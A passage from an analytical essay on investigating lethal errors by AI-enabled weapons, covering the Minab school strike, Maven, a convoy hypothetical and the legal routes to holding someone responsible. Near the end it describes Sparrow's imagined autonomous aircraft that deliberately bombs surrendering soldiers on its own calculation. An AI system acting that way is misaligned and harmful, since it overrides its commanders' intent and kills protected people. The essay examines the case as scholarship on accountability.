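| 08:05 | Villagers reach the trucks | Nothing new | An intelligence officer reads that the brigade has retreated |
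| 08:14 | A family drives off | The camera records mattresses; the software returns "truck", 0.98 | The supervisor is busy with other proposals |
| 08:20 | The truck explodes | The aircraft fires and logs a hit | The report still hasn't reached the supervisor |

The assumption failed at 08:00, and the force could have known by 08:05 at the latest. Better sensors might have shortened those five minutes, but they could not have prevented the delay from 08:05 to 08:20, when an officer had the report and didn't forward it. If the force could not have learned of the change until after 08:20, no supervisor could have prevented the attack, and the investigator should ask instead whether the commander ought to have foreseen the change and set tighter limits.

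In hindsight, it is easy to overstate what someone could have known. One test is to give the 08:05 report to ten officers who don't know the outcome and ask what they would do. The report was a clear warning if nine of them would suspend the attacks, but not if only two would.

The clocks at headquarters and on the aircraft also have to agree. Otherwise, a shot fired before a stop order was sent can appear to have been fired despite it. For example, if the aircraft's clock is two minutes fast, a shot fired at 08:18 is logged at 08:20, after a stop order sent at 08:19.

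### Causes and their traces

| Possible cause | Trace | What could mislead the investigator |
|---|---|---|
| A fault | The system departs from its specification | Jamming can look like a broken part |
| A known limitation | The system meets its specification, and an earlier test report or manual describes the weakness | The report may never have reached the commander |
| Limits set too wide | Every action falls within the limits, but these cover times or places that nobody had checked | The log shows no error at all |
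| Stale data | A fact in the target file is old, and a newer source contradicts it | Someone may have changed the file's date without checking the fact |
| A report that did not arrive | The sender's log contains it and the recipient's doesn't | "Sent" may mean only that it reached a server |
| A warning ignored | The log shows an alert and someone dismissing it | She may have had hundreds of false alerts that day |
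| Enemy deception | Two independent sources disagree, such as the satellite position and the aircraft's own motion sensors | A faulty sensor can cause the same disagreement |

Replaying the attack, by running the saved software on the saved sensor data, helps with the first two rows. If the software labels the family's truck 0.98 again, a temporary hardware fault probably didn't cause the label. If the result differs, the investigator should suspect the hardware or check whether she has the right version of the software. Some software produces different results from run to run, so she may need many replays.

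A failure can have several causes. In the convoy case, either a shorter time limit or a forwarded report would have saved the family. An inquiry that stops at the first cause it finds will tend to blame whoever was most directly involved in the attack.

### The records

The procedure depends on somebody having kept:

- the sensor data, including from moments when the system held its fire
- the exact software version, with its thresholds and target profiles
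- the limits in force, with every change and who made it
- the target file, with a date and source for each fact
- every alert, when it appeared and how the operator responded
- the operator's other actions, and voice and text messages
- messages at both ends, with the state of the radio link
- maintenance records, test reports and the legal review.

A weapon that explodes on impact destroys any data it hasn't transmitted. The army should therefore save a copy of the software and the mission file before launching a drone that has no communications link. The copy will show what the operators instructed the drone to do, though not what its sensors detected.

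### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Both boys and girls studied there, though press reports often call it a girls' school. The Associated Press report *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) places it in the same walled compound as a Revolutionary Guard base. The building belonged to the base until it was fenced off and converted into a school over a decade ago.

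The number of deaths is still in dispute. State media first reported five, and officials reported 108 by that evening, according to Hengaw's *Dozens of schoolgirls killed in missile strike near IRGC base in Minab* (2026). State media soon settled on 168. In April the local prosecutor reduced the figure to 156, including an unborn child. Dhaka Tribune's *Iran says Minab school strike death toll 155* gives the state broadcaster's figure, which appears to be the same count without the unborn child. It consists of 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a driver and a pharmacy technician.

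Airwars (2026), a London group that documents civilian harm, identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Its upper figure is 168. The minimum is probably the most reliable figure, because Airwars generally requires an independent source before it includes a name from Iranian officials in it.

Even the time of the strike is uncertain. Amnesty International (2026) cites a satellite image indicating that the school was still standing at 10:23, and a governor's statement that the strike came at 10:45. Airwars quotes a wounded teacher who said the first missile hit at about 11:16. Iranian state media had announced at 10:15 that schools would close, so if the teacher is right, parents had been collecting children for up to an hour, and anyone watching the site live might have noticed them.

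**The assumption that the building was military had stopped being true years before the attack.** According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, commercial satellite images showed walls between the school and the base by 2017, and painted walls, a football pitch and play markings in 2018. In 2019 a US analyst recorded changes at the site in a system that didn't feed the main targeting database. So the force had about seven years to act on the information, compared with fifteen minutes in the convoy example.

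Accounts differ on what the analyst wrote. Zee News describes a note about changes to the site, while an American official told Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school. A note about new walls would have been a much weaker warning. The official said the people who developed the target didn't know it was a school.

*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development software displayed alerts about intelligence that nobody had re-verified in years, and that commanders in a hurry disregarded them. Analysts had updated the files on mobile and more threatening targets first, so the files on fixed sites like this one had not yet been updated. The alerts flagged old information but didn't mention a school. The investigation therefore has to explain why the note about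 the site never reached the people choosing targets and, separately, why commanders went ahead despite the alerts.

A fault in the missiles looks unlikely. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that the evidence pointed to accurate guided weapons rather than ones whose guidance had failed. Enemy deception also looks unlikely, since the school operated openly and had murals on its walls.

AI's role is less clear. There is no evidence that Maven, the software that helped staff prepare targets, malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. But Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that some staff expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence. Its maker, Palantir, says the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If both accounts are right, nobody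 was checking whether the intelligence was out of date, though some staff thought Maven was.

Suppose an analyst and a program each catch half of all outdated entries, independently of each other. Together they miss a quarter. But if the program doesn't check for outdated entries, and the analyst stops looking because she trusts it, all of them get through, even though the program works as its makers designed it to.

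Maven also reportedly cut some preparation from hours to minutes, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If 1% of the files behind 1,000 targets were wrong in this way (an invented figure), US forces would have struck ten wrong buildings in a day. The teams that map civilians around targets did not review the Minab site. Central Command ran the attack, and its team had shrunk from ten people to one. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon targeting adviser, told The Intercept (2026) that old imagery is common and is only the start of checking a target. He told Associated Press that the Pentagon's list of protected sites was known to be out of date. Outdated intelligence is the best-supported cause, and trust in AI is one reason nobody caught it.

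Palantir has since added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it, and they have reportedly found some anomalies. An investigator who tested only the new version could wrongly conclude that staff in February had ignored a working check, so she needs to test the old version too.

Some of these findings rest on better evidence than others. Outsiders can examine the satellite images and the fragments of an American Tomahawk missile, a type Iran doesn't have. Accounts of the 2019 note, the dismissed alerts and the reliance on Maven come from officials who spoke anonymously about records the public hasn't seen. Some of those officials may have wanted to shift blame to another office. The public doesn't know who approved the target or whether anyone looked at a recent image first.

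### Who has answered for Minab

No one appears to have been punished for the Iran school strike. A US official and another person familiar with the targeting confirmed to The Washington Post (2026) in March that an initial inquiry pointed to an American strike, but President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." The Pentagon began its investigation in March and interviewed service members. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military delayed a related review of the intelligence.

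Central Command commissioned the investigation and was reviewing its findings in the summer, so the organisation that carried out the attack also had a say in the account of it. By October, officials said the report had been nearly complete for several months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until after the elections. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have published it by early December. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon would decide when it is complete.

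In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026). The mission concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building, and rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had hit it by accident. US forces may still not have known that the building was a school, and the mission also cited a failure to verify the target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed such a failure.

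The White House dismissed the UN finding, but the mission also accused Tehran of crimes against humanity, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, so it wasn't obviously partial to Iran. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the mission can't convict anyone. Iran says it has started legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reports in *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), citing Iranian state television. There seems to be no independent confirmation.

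### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

Outside investigators relied on wreckage rather than leaked information to study the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The wreckage reportedly contained a processor and apparently no antenna for an operator link, so they inferred that the drone had been flying autonomously.

A processor shows only that the drone could run software on board, which drones also do to navigate or to hold on to a target that a pilot has already chosen. The missing antenna is better evidence, though an explosion can tear one off. Some drones in this war receive their pilot's commands through a fibre-optic cable and don't need a radio antenna for control, so an investigator should also look for a cable spool.

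Suppose, with invented figures, that one in ten drones of this kind flies without a pilot, and that 90% of those leave wreckage with neither an antenna nor cable parts. Suppose also that 20% of piloted drones leave wreckage without an antenna, and 4% leave wreckage with neither an antenna nor cable parts. If investigators find no antenna, the chance that nobody was steering rises from 10% to about 33%. If they also find no cable parts, it rises to about 71%.

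If the drone had no link, nobody could have called it off, but that wouldn't show that software chose the target, because a missile flying to fixed coordinates needs no link either. Investigators would need other evidence, such as readable memory, video of the flight or intact drones from the same batch, to support Moffett's account that developers had trained the drones to find fuel canisters and that this one miscalculated its path. If they recovered the software, they could test it on pictures of canisters and of people.

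The wreckage also can't show what the people who launched the drone expected. If they knew that this model often missed its path near buildings, the deaths came from a known limitation. If the model had never done this before, the deaths may have come from a fault. That evidence would be in Russian test reports, which Ukrainian investigators are unlikely to see.

### Secrecy, opaque software and logs

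The legal scholar Ashley Deeks, in *The Double Black Box* (2025), describes two obstacles to holding governments to account for their use of AI in national security. Governments keep their decisions secret, and the software produces results that people find hard to explain. Each obstacle makes the other worse. Outsiders can test a program they don't understand, but only if they can get a copy. Without one, they can ask officials why the program recommended a target, but the officials may not know.

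So far, Minab is better evidence for the first obstacle. The records that seem to matter most are a note, some alerts and the dates in a file. An ordinary reader could understand them if the Pentagon released them. Opaque software would matter more if a neural network had picked the school from thousands of images. Replaying the case would then show that the network gave the school a high score, but not necessarily why.

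*Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) argues that autonomous weapons could make violations of humanitarian law harder to investigate in some ways and easier in others. Unpredictable, opaque software makes it harder to collect and assess information about an incident. The number of people involved adds to the difficulty, because an investigator may have to connect small failings by a developer, a buyer and a commander. But digital logs and audits could help trace an act back to the people behind it. The practical effect isn't well understood, and the paper recommends that states explain how they investigate harmful incidents and identify technical features that affect tracing.

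Logs are especially useful to investigators when witnesses' memories are unreliable. Several crew members on the Vincennes reported that the airliner was descending, but the ship's recordings contradicted them. Without those recordings, investigators might have believed the crew members because their accounts agreed.

A log contains only what its designers chose to record. It may show that an officer dismissed an alert after two seconds, but not that she had just phoned someone to check. Investigators still have to interview people, ideally before showing them the log, so that it doesn't change what they remember.

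The army that made the mistake usually holds the log and could alter it. Engineers can make alterations easier to detect by giving each entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. Changing one entry then changes every later code. If the army deposits the latest code with an outside body every hour, an inspector can check whether the earlier entries still match. This helps reveal rewriting, but it doesn't help if the army never recorded something or refuses to hand over the log.

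An army may have good reasons to hide how its sensors work, but it can usually say what kind of cause it found without revealing those details. When an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details of the operation in less than a month. The need to protect military secrets therefore doesn't by itself explain why the Minab report was still unpublished nine months after the strike.

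## Who answers in law for the error

An investigator can establish who knew what at 08:05, but the legal consequences also depend on the type of proceeding. Criminal courts look for a guilty state of mind in one person. Military disciplinary bodies look for carelessness. A claim against a state requires only that its forces broke a rule, even if no individual is guilty. The same attack could therefore lead to a prison sentence, a reprimand, a payment to the family's relatives or nothing at all.

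### The person who ordered the attack

The Rome Statute, a 1998 treaty, set up the International Criminal Court (ICC) and defines the crimes it can try. These include intentionally directing an attack against civilians, and launching an attack knowing it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. The United States, Russia and Israel aren't members, although the court can try their citizens for crimes committed in a member state.

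Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, a conviction normally requires intent and knowledge. As Bo and colleagues explain, a person intends a result if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Spadaro (2023) notes in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that the ICC's appeals judges take the quoted phrase to mean virtual certainty.

The commander who launched the convoy aircraft at 06:00 meant to attack soldiers, so she isn't guilty of intentionally attacking civilians. Even if she had thought each truck had a 10% chance of carrying villagers, that would be far from virtual certainty. But over 30 attacks, the chance of hitting villagers at least once would be 96%. It isn't clear whether a court would consider each truck or the whole mission. A charge usually concerns a particular attack, which favours the commander, but one order covered all 30.

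Under Article 32, a mistake of fact clears a defendant only if, because of it, she lacked the state of mind the crime requires. A commander who honestly believed that soldiers were in the truck didn't intend to attack civilians. The article doesn't explicitly require her belief to be reasonable, though judges may doubt that a very unreasonable belief was honest. If she knew that villagers were driving the truck but thought the law let her attack any army truck, her mistake was about the law, which is usually not an excuse.

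An honest mistake can protect an officer from prosecution, as it did in a German case that involved no autonomous weapon. In September 2009, Colonel Georg Klein ordered American jets to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked near Kunduz in Afghanistan. The tankers were stuck in a river, and villagers had come to collect the fuel. The bombs killed dozens of civilians. German federal prosecutors closed the case in 2010 because Klein had believed an informant who said that only insurgents were there.

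### Whether recklessness is enough

Recklessness means foreseeing a risk and taking it without justification. Lawyers disagree about whether a reckless attack on civilians is a war crime, and the answer depends partly on which treaty a court applies.

Additional Protocol I requires that the attacker act "wilfully" and that civilians die or suffer injury. According to Bo and colleagues, the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol treats recklessness as wilful, and international tribunals have agreed, though some scholars still dispute it. Article 30 of the Rome Statute doesn't mention recklessness, and many scholars conclude that the ICC generally can't convict anyone on that basis.

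Others point out that the Statute's article on war crimes uses the word "intentionally", which may cover more than Article 30 does. It might include *dolus eventualis*, a continental European legal concept in which a person foresees a harmful result as likely and accepts it. The narrower reading fits Article 30 better, because foreseeing that a result may occur is not the same as knowing that it will. But national courts apply national law, which can set a lower standard.

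This dispute matters if the commander hears at 08:05 that the army has gone, thinks villagers may well have taken some of the trucks, and lets the aircraft continue. She is reckless, but she isn't virtually certain that the next truck contains civilians. She could be guilty of a war crime under the ICRC's reading of the Protocol, but the ICC would probably not convict her.

Her lawyers could also argue that she did nothing after 08:05. She launched the aircraft lawfully at 06:00 and then failed to stop it. The Protocol requires states to punish grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to do so. But Bo and colleagues report that lawyers disagree about whether customary law makes such a failure a war crime, and that the Rome Statute's drafters couldn't agree on a general rule about omissions. Failing to take precautions isn't a war crime in itself, although a prosecutor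 can use it as evidence of the commander's intent.

Documents from the weapon's legal review can help the prosecutor too. If the manual approves the aircraft for one-hour missions over desert and the commander sends it past three villages for four hours, the manual helps show that she knew the risk. It is less clear how much she must know about the software. Some experts say complex weapons demand greater technical knowledge, while others think she needs to know only what the weapon is likely to do in the attack she is planning. The second standard is more realistic, because a commander doesn't need to know how a neural network works to understand that the aircraft ignores civilians in army trucks.

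### The superior who should have known

*Superior responsibility*, also called command responsibility, is a commander's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. It has three conditions:

- The commander had effective control over the subordinates.
- She knew about their crimes, or should have known.
- She didn't take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or punish them.

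The ICC applies the "should have known" test to military commanders. A civilian superior is liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

Applying this to autonomous weapons would spare a prosecutor from having to prove that the commander knew about the family, but Spadaro objects that a weapon is not a subordinate. Effective control is a relationship between people, and a commander exercises it partly by training, promoting and punishing her subordinates. She can switch off the aircraft or have engineers reprogram it, but she can't discipline it or send it to court.

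The legal scholars Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias disagree, pointing out that commanders can withdraw an autonomous weapon, replace it or restrict it to an area, much as they can with soldiers. Spadaro replies that commanders make these decisions about every kind of weapon, and nobody treats other weapons as subordinates.

Lawyers also disagree about whether a commander can be held responsible if the weapon has not committed a complete crime, which normally requires both a harmful act and a guilty mind. Some hold that a superior can still be guilty when the subordinate has an excuse such as diminished mental capacity. Buchan and Tsagourias infer that the harmful act alone is enough, so a machine could supply it. Spadaro answers that such excuses are exceptional among people, while a machine can never form the necessary intent. Spadaro's position is more convincing, because command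 responsibility rests partly on the duty to punish offenders, and a commander can't punish a machine.

Having a human operator doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If the supervisor of the convoy aircraft honestly believed that soldiers were in the truck, she committed no crime, so her commander isn't liable for one either. This is true even if the commander should have known about the villagers, because that lower standard applies only if a prosecutor first proves that a subordinate committed a complete crime.

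Spadaro argues that after a first mistake, both the operator and her superior are on notice that the weapon may cause another violation of the law. The superior may have to ground the weapon until engineers have fixed it. A superior who lets a subordinate keep using it can be liable for failing to prevent a war crime that the subordinate commits with the required state of mind.

Chris Jenks, an American law professor, goes further in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*. In his example, a crewed aircraft and an AI-enabled one each mistake a school for a command post. Their commander knows this but sends both out again, and they hit more of the wrong buildings. Jenks thinks she is criminally liable for either system if she knew or should have known that using it would break the law and could have intervened. He doesn't explain how the uncrewed system meets the requirement of a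 guilty subordinate. He questions whether the test is fair to commanders, because developers build a tolerance for risk into the system before commanders receive it.

### Military discipline

Carelessness alone isn't a war crime under either treaty, but it can end a military career. American military law defines simple negligence as a lack of the care a reasonably careful person would have shown in similar circumstances. An American service member who negligently fails to perform a duty can face a court-martial for dereliction, or a lesser penalty such as a reprimand. Bo and colleagues add that in some states, certain war crimes are punishable even when committed through negligence.

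Disciplinary action suits the case of the officer who read about the retreat at 08:05 and didn't forward the report, because a prosecutor would struggle to show that the officer meant to harm civilians. A disciplinary board would need to show only that forwarding such reports was part of the job and that a careful officer would have done it within fifteen minutes. If no procedure said who should receive the report, the fault may lie with whoever organised the headquarters.

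In October 2015, an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz run by Médecins Sans Frontières, killing 42 people. The crew and the soldiers directing them had mistaken the hospital for a Taliban-held building. The US military accepted that the attack broke the law of war, but said it wasn't a war crime because it was unintentional. It disciplined 16 people and brought no criminal charges.

The main weakness of military discipline is that the army that made the mistake decides whether to impose it. Penalties are often light and confidential, and the victims' relatives have little say. German officials considered opening a disciplinary case against Klein but decided not to.

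### Developers and suppliers

A developer who deliberately programs a weapon to attack civilians could be guilty of a war crime. Convicting a developer who delivered a bad product is much harder. As Spadaro points out, a prosecutor must show a link to an armed conflict and that the developer's work caused the crime, but the developer may have written the software years before the war. To convict someone of helping with a crime, the ICC must usually also find that they acted for the purpose of facilitating it. A supplier who hides a faulty radio link to keep a contract probably doesn't have that purpose and hopes the fault never matters.

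Jenks discusses an alternative that legal scholar Geoffrey Corn calls *procurement accountability*. Testers would be criminally liable if they knew or should have known that a weapon might make an error, such as mistaking a school for a command post, and failed to reduce the risk when they could have. This would place liability closer to the people who can fix the problem. It would also make testing legally risky, so testers might protect themselves by approving only very narrow uses, though arguably they should do that anyway.

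A civil claim for money doesn't require a crime, but American suppliers have strong protection. The Supreme Court set out the *government contractor defence* in 1988, in *Boyle v. United Technologies*. A Marine pilot had drowned after his helicopter crashed into the sea, and his father blamed an escape hatch that opened outwards against the water. Under the Court's test, a supplier isn't liable for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

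1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment met them.
3. The supplier warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government didn't.

If the maker of the convoy aircraft told the Pentagon that the recall link often failed, and the Pentagon bought the aircraft anyway, the defence would probably succeed. If the maker kept quiet about a danger that the Pentagon didn't know of, the third condition would not be met.

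Relatives of people killed by such an error could still lose in court. Families of people who died on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the US government and companies involved in building the Aegis system on the ship that shot the plane down. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected their claims. American law bars claims against the government over the combat activities of its forces, and the court held that the companies were protected too. Judges have since disagreed about how far this protection extends to contractors.

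The government is in a better position than the relatives to sue. If a supplier knowingly certified that a faulty link met the contract, the government could seek triple damages under the False Claims Act. The money would go to the government, with a share for any whistleblower who brought the case, and none to the relatives.

### The state

A state is responsible for an act if international law attributes the act to it and the act breaks one of its international obligations. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, stresses that this responsibility doesn't require proof of an individual's guilt. When an autonomous weapon is used, its acts are still attributable to the state,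 because the commander who decided to use it is part of that state.

State responsibility also covers failures to act, and several people's small failures can add up to one breach. It therefore fits the convoy case best in law, because one officer had the report and another had the means to stop the aircraft.

The difficult question is whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaks the law at all. Pacholska illustrates this with villagers who flee an attack at night, carrying machetes for protection, and approach a foreign army's base. The base has a gun that can detect approaching people. The villagers don't respond to lights and warnings. In one version, the gun's software flags them, sentries confirm that they look hostile, and the commander authorises fire. In the other, the gun fires without anyone confirming the target.

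Pacholska argues that the first attack may not break the rule of distinction if the commander took every feasible precaution. The second attack does, because the army plainly didn't do everything practical to verify the target. The convoy case is closer to the second. The staff had checked the road at 06:00, but nobody looked at the family's truck before the aircraft fired.

Some scholars think even the first attack is unlawful, since the basic rule of distinction doesn't mention intent. Others say that nobody can "direct" an attack against civilians by honest mistake. Pacholska finds modest support for the second view in a 2005 ruling on the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia, a 2017 British judgment, and the official positions of Israel, New Zealand and the United States. On this second view, a state's liability doesn't depend on whether anyone committed a crime, but it can depend on what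 its officers reasonably believed.

A state that breaks the law owes *reparation*. It can restore what the victims lost, pay compensation, or give satisfaction, for example by formally acknowledging the breach. When a family has been killed, reparation usually means money and an acknowledgement, but relatives often can't enforce either. States are generally immune from such claims in each other's courts, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

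Governments often pay *ex gratia*, meaning without accepting a legal duty. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians on Flight 655, without admitting liability. Germany paid families $5,000 each after the 2009 tanker attack, and its courts later rejected claims for more. Pacholska points out that states also pay ex gratia after obvious violations, so such a payment is poor evidence of whether an attack was lawful.

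### Four versions of the convoy

The family dies at 08:20 in every version below, but different people know different things.

- The commander learns at 08:05 that the army has abandoned its trucks. She lets the attack run.
- An officer at headquarters learns of the withdrawal and doesn't tell the supervisor.
- The supervisor sends a stop order at 08:08, but the recall link fails. The supplier knew that it was unreliable and hadn't told the army.
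- Nobody in the force could have learned of the withdrawal in time, and nobody could reasonably have foreseen at 06:00 that villagers would take the trucks.

| Route | The commander knew | Headquarters didn't pass it on | The supplier knew about the link | Nobody could have known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War crime by the person in charge | Possible; lawyers disagree about recklessness and failures to act | Unlikely, because nobody with control intended harm to civilians | No | No |
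| Superior responsibility | Only if a subordinate also committed a crime | No, without a subordinate's crime | No, unless later crimes follow | No |
| Military discipline | Yes | Likely for the officer or whoever organised the reporting | Only for careless testers or buyers | No |
| Supplier's liability | No | No | To the government, quite possibly; to the relatives, doubtful | No |
| State responsibility | Yes | Probably | Depends on whether proper tests would have found the fault | Probably not; lawyers disagree about honest mistakes |

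Even the commander who knew of the withdrawal might escape conviction. She knew from it that the trucks no longer mattered much, but not necessarily that civilians were in them. If she also knew that villagers had taken them, the case against her would be far stronger, and the remaining obstacle would be that she only failed to act. That obstacle would disappear if her permission to attack had expired every 15 minutes, because she would have had to act by renewing it after 08:05. An expiring permission therefore makes responsibility clearer as well as protecting people on the road.

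When headquarters doesn't pass on the report, the officer knows about the retreat but isn't running the attack, and the supervisor can stop the aircraft but doesn't know that she should. A criminal court can't find someone guilty by combining one person's knowledge with another's control. For a claim against the state, it is enough that its forces failed to take a feasible precaution, and forwarding a report is clearly feasible. A state that reads the duty to cancel narrowly could reply that the facts never became apparent to anyone running the attack, but it would still have to defend how it organised its headquarters.

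Because the link was faulty, much of the blame lies outside the army. A private company's concealment doesn't automatically count as the state's conduct, and Pacholska notes that a simple mechanical malfunction usually excuses a state. An overlooked design fault is different, because states must review new weapons before using them. If a week of realistic jamming tests would have exposed the fault, the state can't easily blame its supplier.

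If nobody could have known that civilians were in the vehicle, most lawyers would find no crime and no negligence. Those who regard distinction as a purely objective rule would still hold the state responsible, because its aircraft attacked civilians. This situation is rarer than it sounds, because it isn't hard to foresee that people in a war will flee in abandoned vehicles.

### Why the law handles mistakes poorly

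A family dies in all four versions in the table, but only one version is a possible war crime. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, argues that this is a weakness in the law of war crimes, which mainly covers harm that somebody intended. Prosecutions over how armies conduct attacks are rare even when no AI is involved. By 2025 nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or other AI targeting system.

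Heller, to whom Bo is replying, argues that autonomous weapons don't create a new problem, because a soldier who attacks a vehicle he honestly mistakes for an enemy tank isn't a criminal either. He thinks a gap in accountability should worry people only if it is larger with machines than with soldiers, and he expects accurate machines to make fewer mistakes. Jenks raises a similar point about the two schools, asking why people who accept that a pilot's reasonable mistake isn't a crime would demand that someone go to prison when software makes the same mistake.

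Bo agrees that the gap is older than AI, but not that it is inevitable. Drawing on work by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, she describes a process in which everyone can blame somebody else. The analyst who estimates casualties blames pressure from the commander, the commander blames the intelligence, and calling the result a "mistake" hides a fault in the whole system. AI adds more people to this process, including those who label the training data and those who test the software.

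Heller is right about the law as it stands, and the German tanker case supports him. But he compares mistakes one at a time. If an army moves a decision from a pilot to a chain of twenty people who each know a little, it may make fewer mistakes but have no one to punish for a larger share of them, though nobody has measured either effect.

Bo also warns against blaming whoever is nearest. In some aviation accidents, investigators and courts continued to focus on the pilot even as automation took over more of the flying. The supervisor on the convoy road would be easy to blame in the same way, because her name would be on the log. Bo expects future cases to depend more on failures to supervise and on risks that people should have foreseen. Courts can partly make this shift themselves, but they can't convict people of carelessness under treaties that require intent.

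### What current proposals would change

The UN draft's clause that responsibility can't pass to machines restates existing law, since no international court can try a weapon. The draft also refers to a "chain of human command and control". The campaign Stop Killer Robots argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that people can be meaningfully responsible only if they have meaningful control over the weapon. That criticism is reasonable, because a clause saying that somebody must be responsible doesn't identify that person or change what a prosecutor has to prove, and it wouldn't alter any entry in the table.

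A requirement to verify each target, like the one negotiators removed in September, would have done more, because the state would have broken it in any version of the case where nobody checked the truck. The state could not have relied on an honest mistake as a defence. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the text's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards. A Reuters report carried by ThePrint in March described the underlying dispute, in which Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough, while other states want new rules to close gaps in accountability. The new two-year process leaves this dispute open. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, notes that any single country can block a result.

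Some scholars would extend superior responsibility to machines by amending the Rome Statute, agreeing a new treaty or changing military manuals. Spadaro opposes this because it could make a commander a war criminal for mere negligence, or even for being in charge in name only. Extending the doctrine would help prosecutors most when the commander is least to blame. A separate, lesser offence of negligently using a weapon would be fairer, and states could already create one in national law.

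The clause on the Minab report in the US House's draft defence bill could reveal who knew what, but it creates no offence and gives victims no right to sue. The AI LEAD Act, a broader bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers over defective products. It was written with consumer products such as chatbots in mind, so relatives suing over a weapon would probably still face the contractor defence and the bar on claims about combat. Both bills lapse if they haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

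Two proposals would make the state answerable. Pacholska suggests treating future weapons that can rewrite their own rules as agents of the state that uses them, so that victims wouldn't need to show that a commander did wrong. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes "war torts", under which states would pay for civilian harm in war even when the attack was lawful. Of all these changes, only Crootof's would clearly secure compensation for the relatives when nobody could have known. The states that carry out the most attacks would also pay the most, which is a good reason to doubt that they will agree to it.

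## Whether an error can leave nobody responsible

If nobody could have known that villagers had taken the trucks, the law would probably punish no one for the family's deaths. The family's relatives could still ask who was to blame. Some philosophers think the answer may be nobody, because autonomous machines create a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which someone ought to be responsible but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Critics reply that the people who build and use the machines remain responsible, or that war has always included such deaths.

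### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004) introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* by looking at how people normally divide responsibility for a machine. An operating manual describes what the machine will do, so a user who follows it has control and is responsible for the results. If the machine behaves differently, the manufacturer is responsible instead. For example, someone who burns down her house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

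A machine that keeps learning doesn't fit this division, because no manual can fully describe what it will do. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. A system that learns by trial and error will make errors even if its designers did everything right.

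Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an intelligent aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and they no longer control what it has learned, much as parents don't control their grown children. The commander's orders influenced the aircraft's choice but didn't determine it. Nobody can punish the aircraft, because it would have to suffer in a way that people would take seriously.

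Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she had enough control over its cause and knew, or could have known, the relevant facts.
2. Autonomous machines sometimes cause harm that no designer, commander or operator could control or foresee well enough.
3. The machine can't be responsible.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that autonomous machines cause.
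5. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if there is typically nobody responsible for the deaths it causes.
6. So it is wrong to fight with such machines.

Matthias identifies the responsibility gap but thinks that giving up learning machines is unrealistic. Sparrow concludes that armies shouldn't use them. He argues that killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why they died.

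### Whether the convoy is such a case

In the version of the convoy case where nobody could have known, the commander had some control, because she could have kept the aircraft on the ground. But if responsibility requires knowledge as well as control, she isn't to blame.

It is less clear that the machine created the gap. The aircraft did what any user would have expected from its manual, and only the villagers did something unexpected. The aircraft's recogniser doesn't learn in flight, so Matthias's rule for ordinary machines would make the user responsible. Sparrow also compares weapons that are merely unpredictable to long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the attack accepts that shells may land off target. His argument for a gap applies better to AI agents, such as one that destroys a bridge its commander never thought of.

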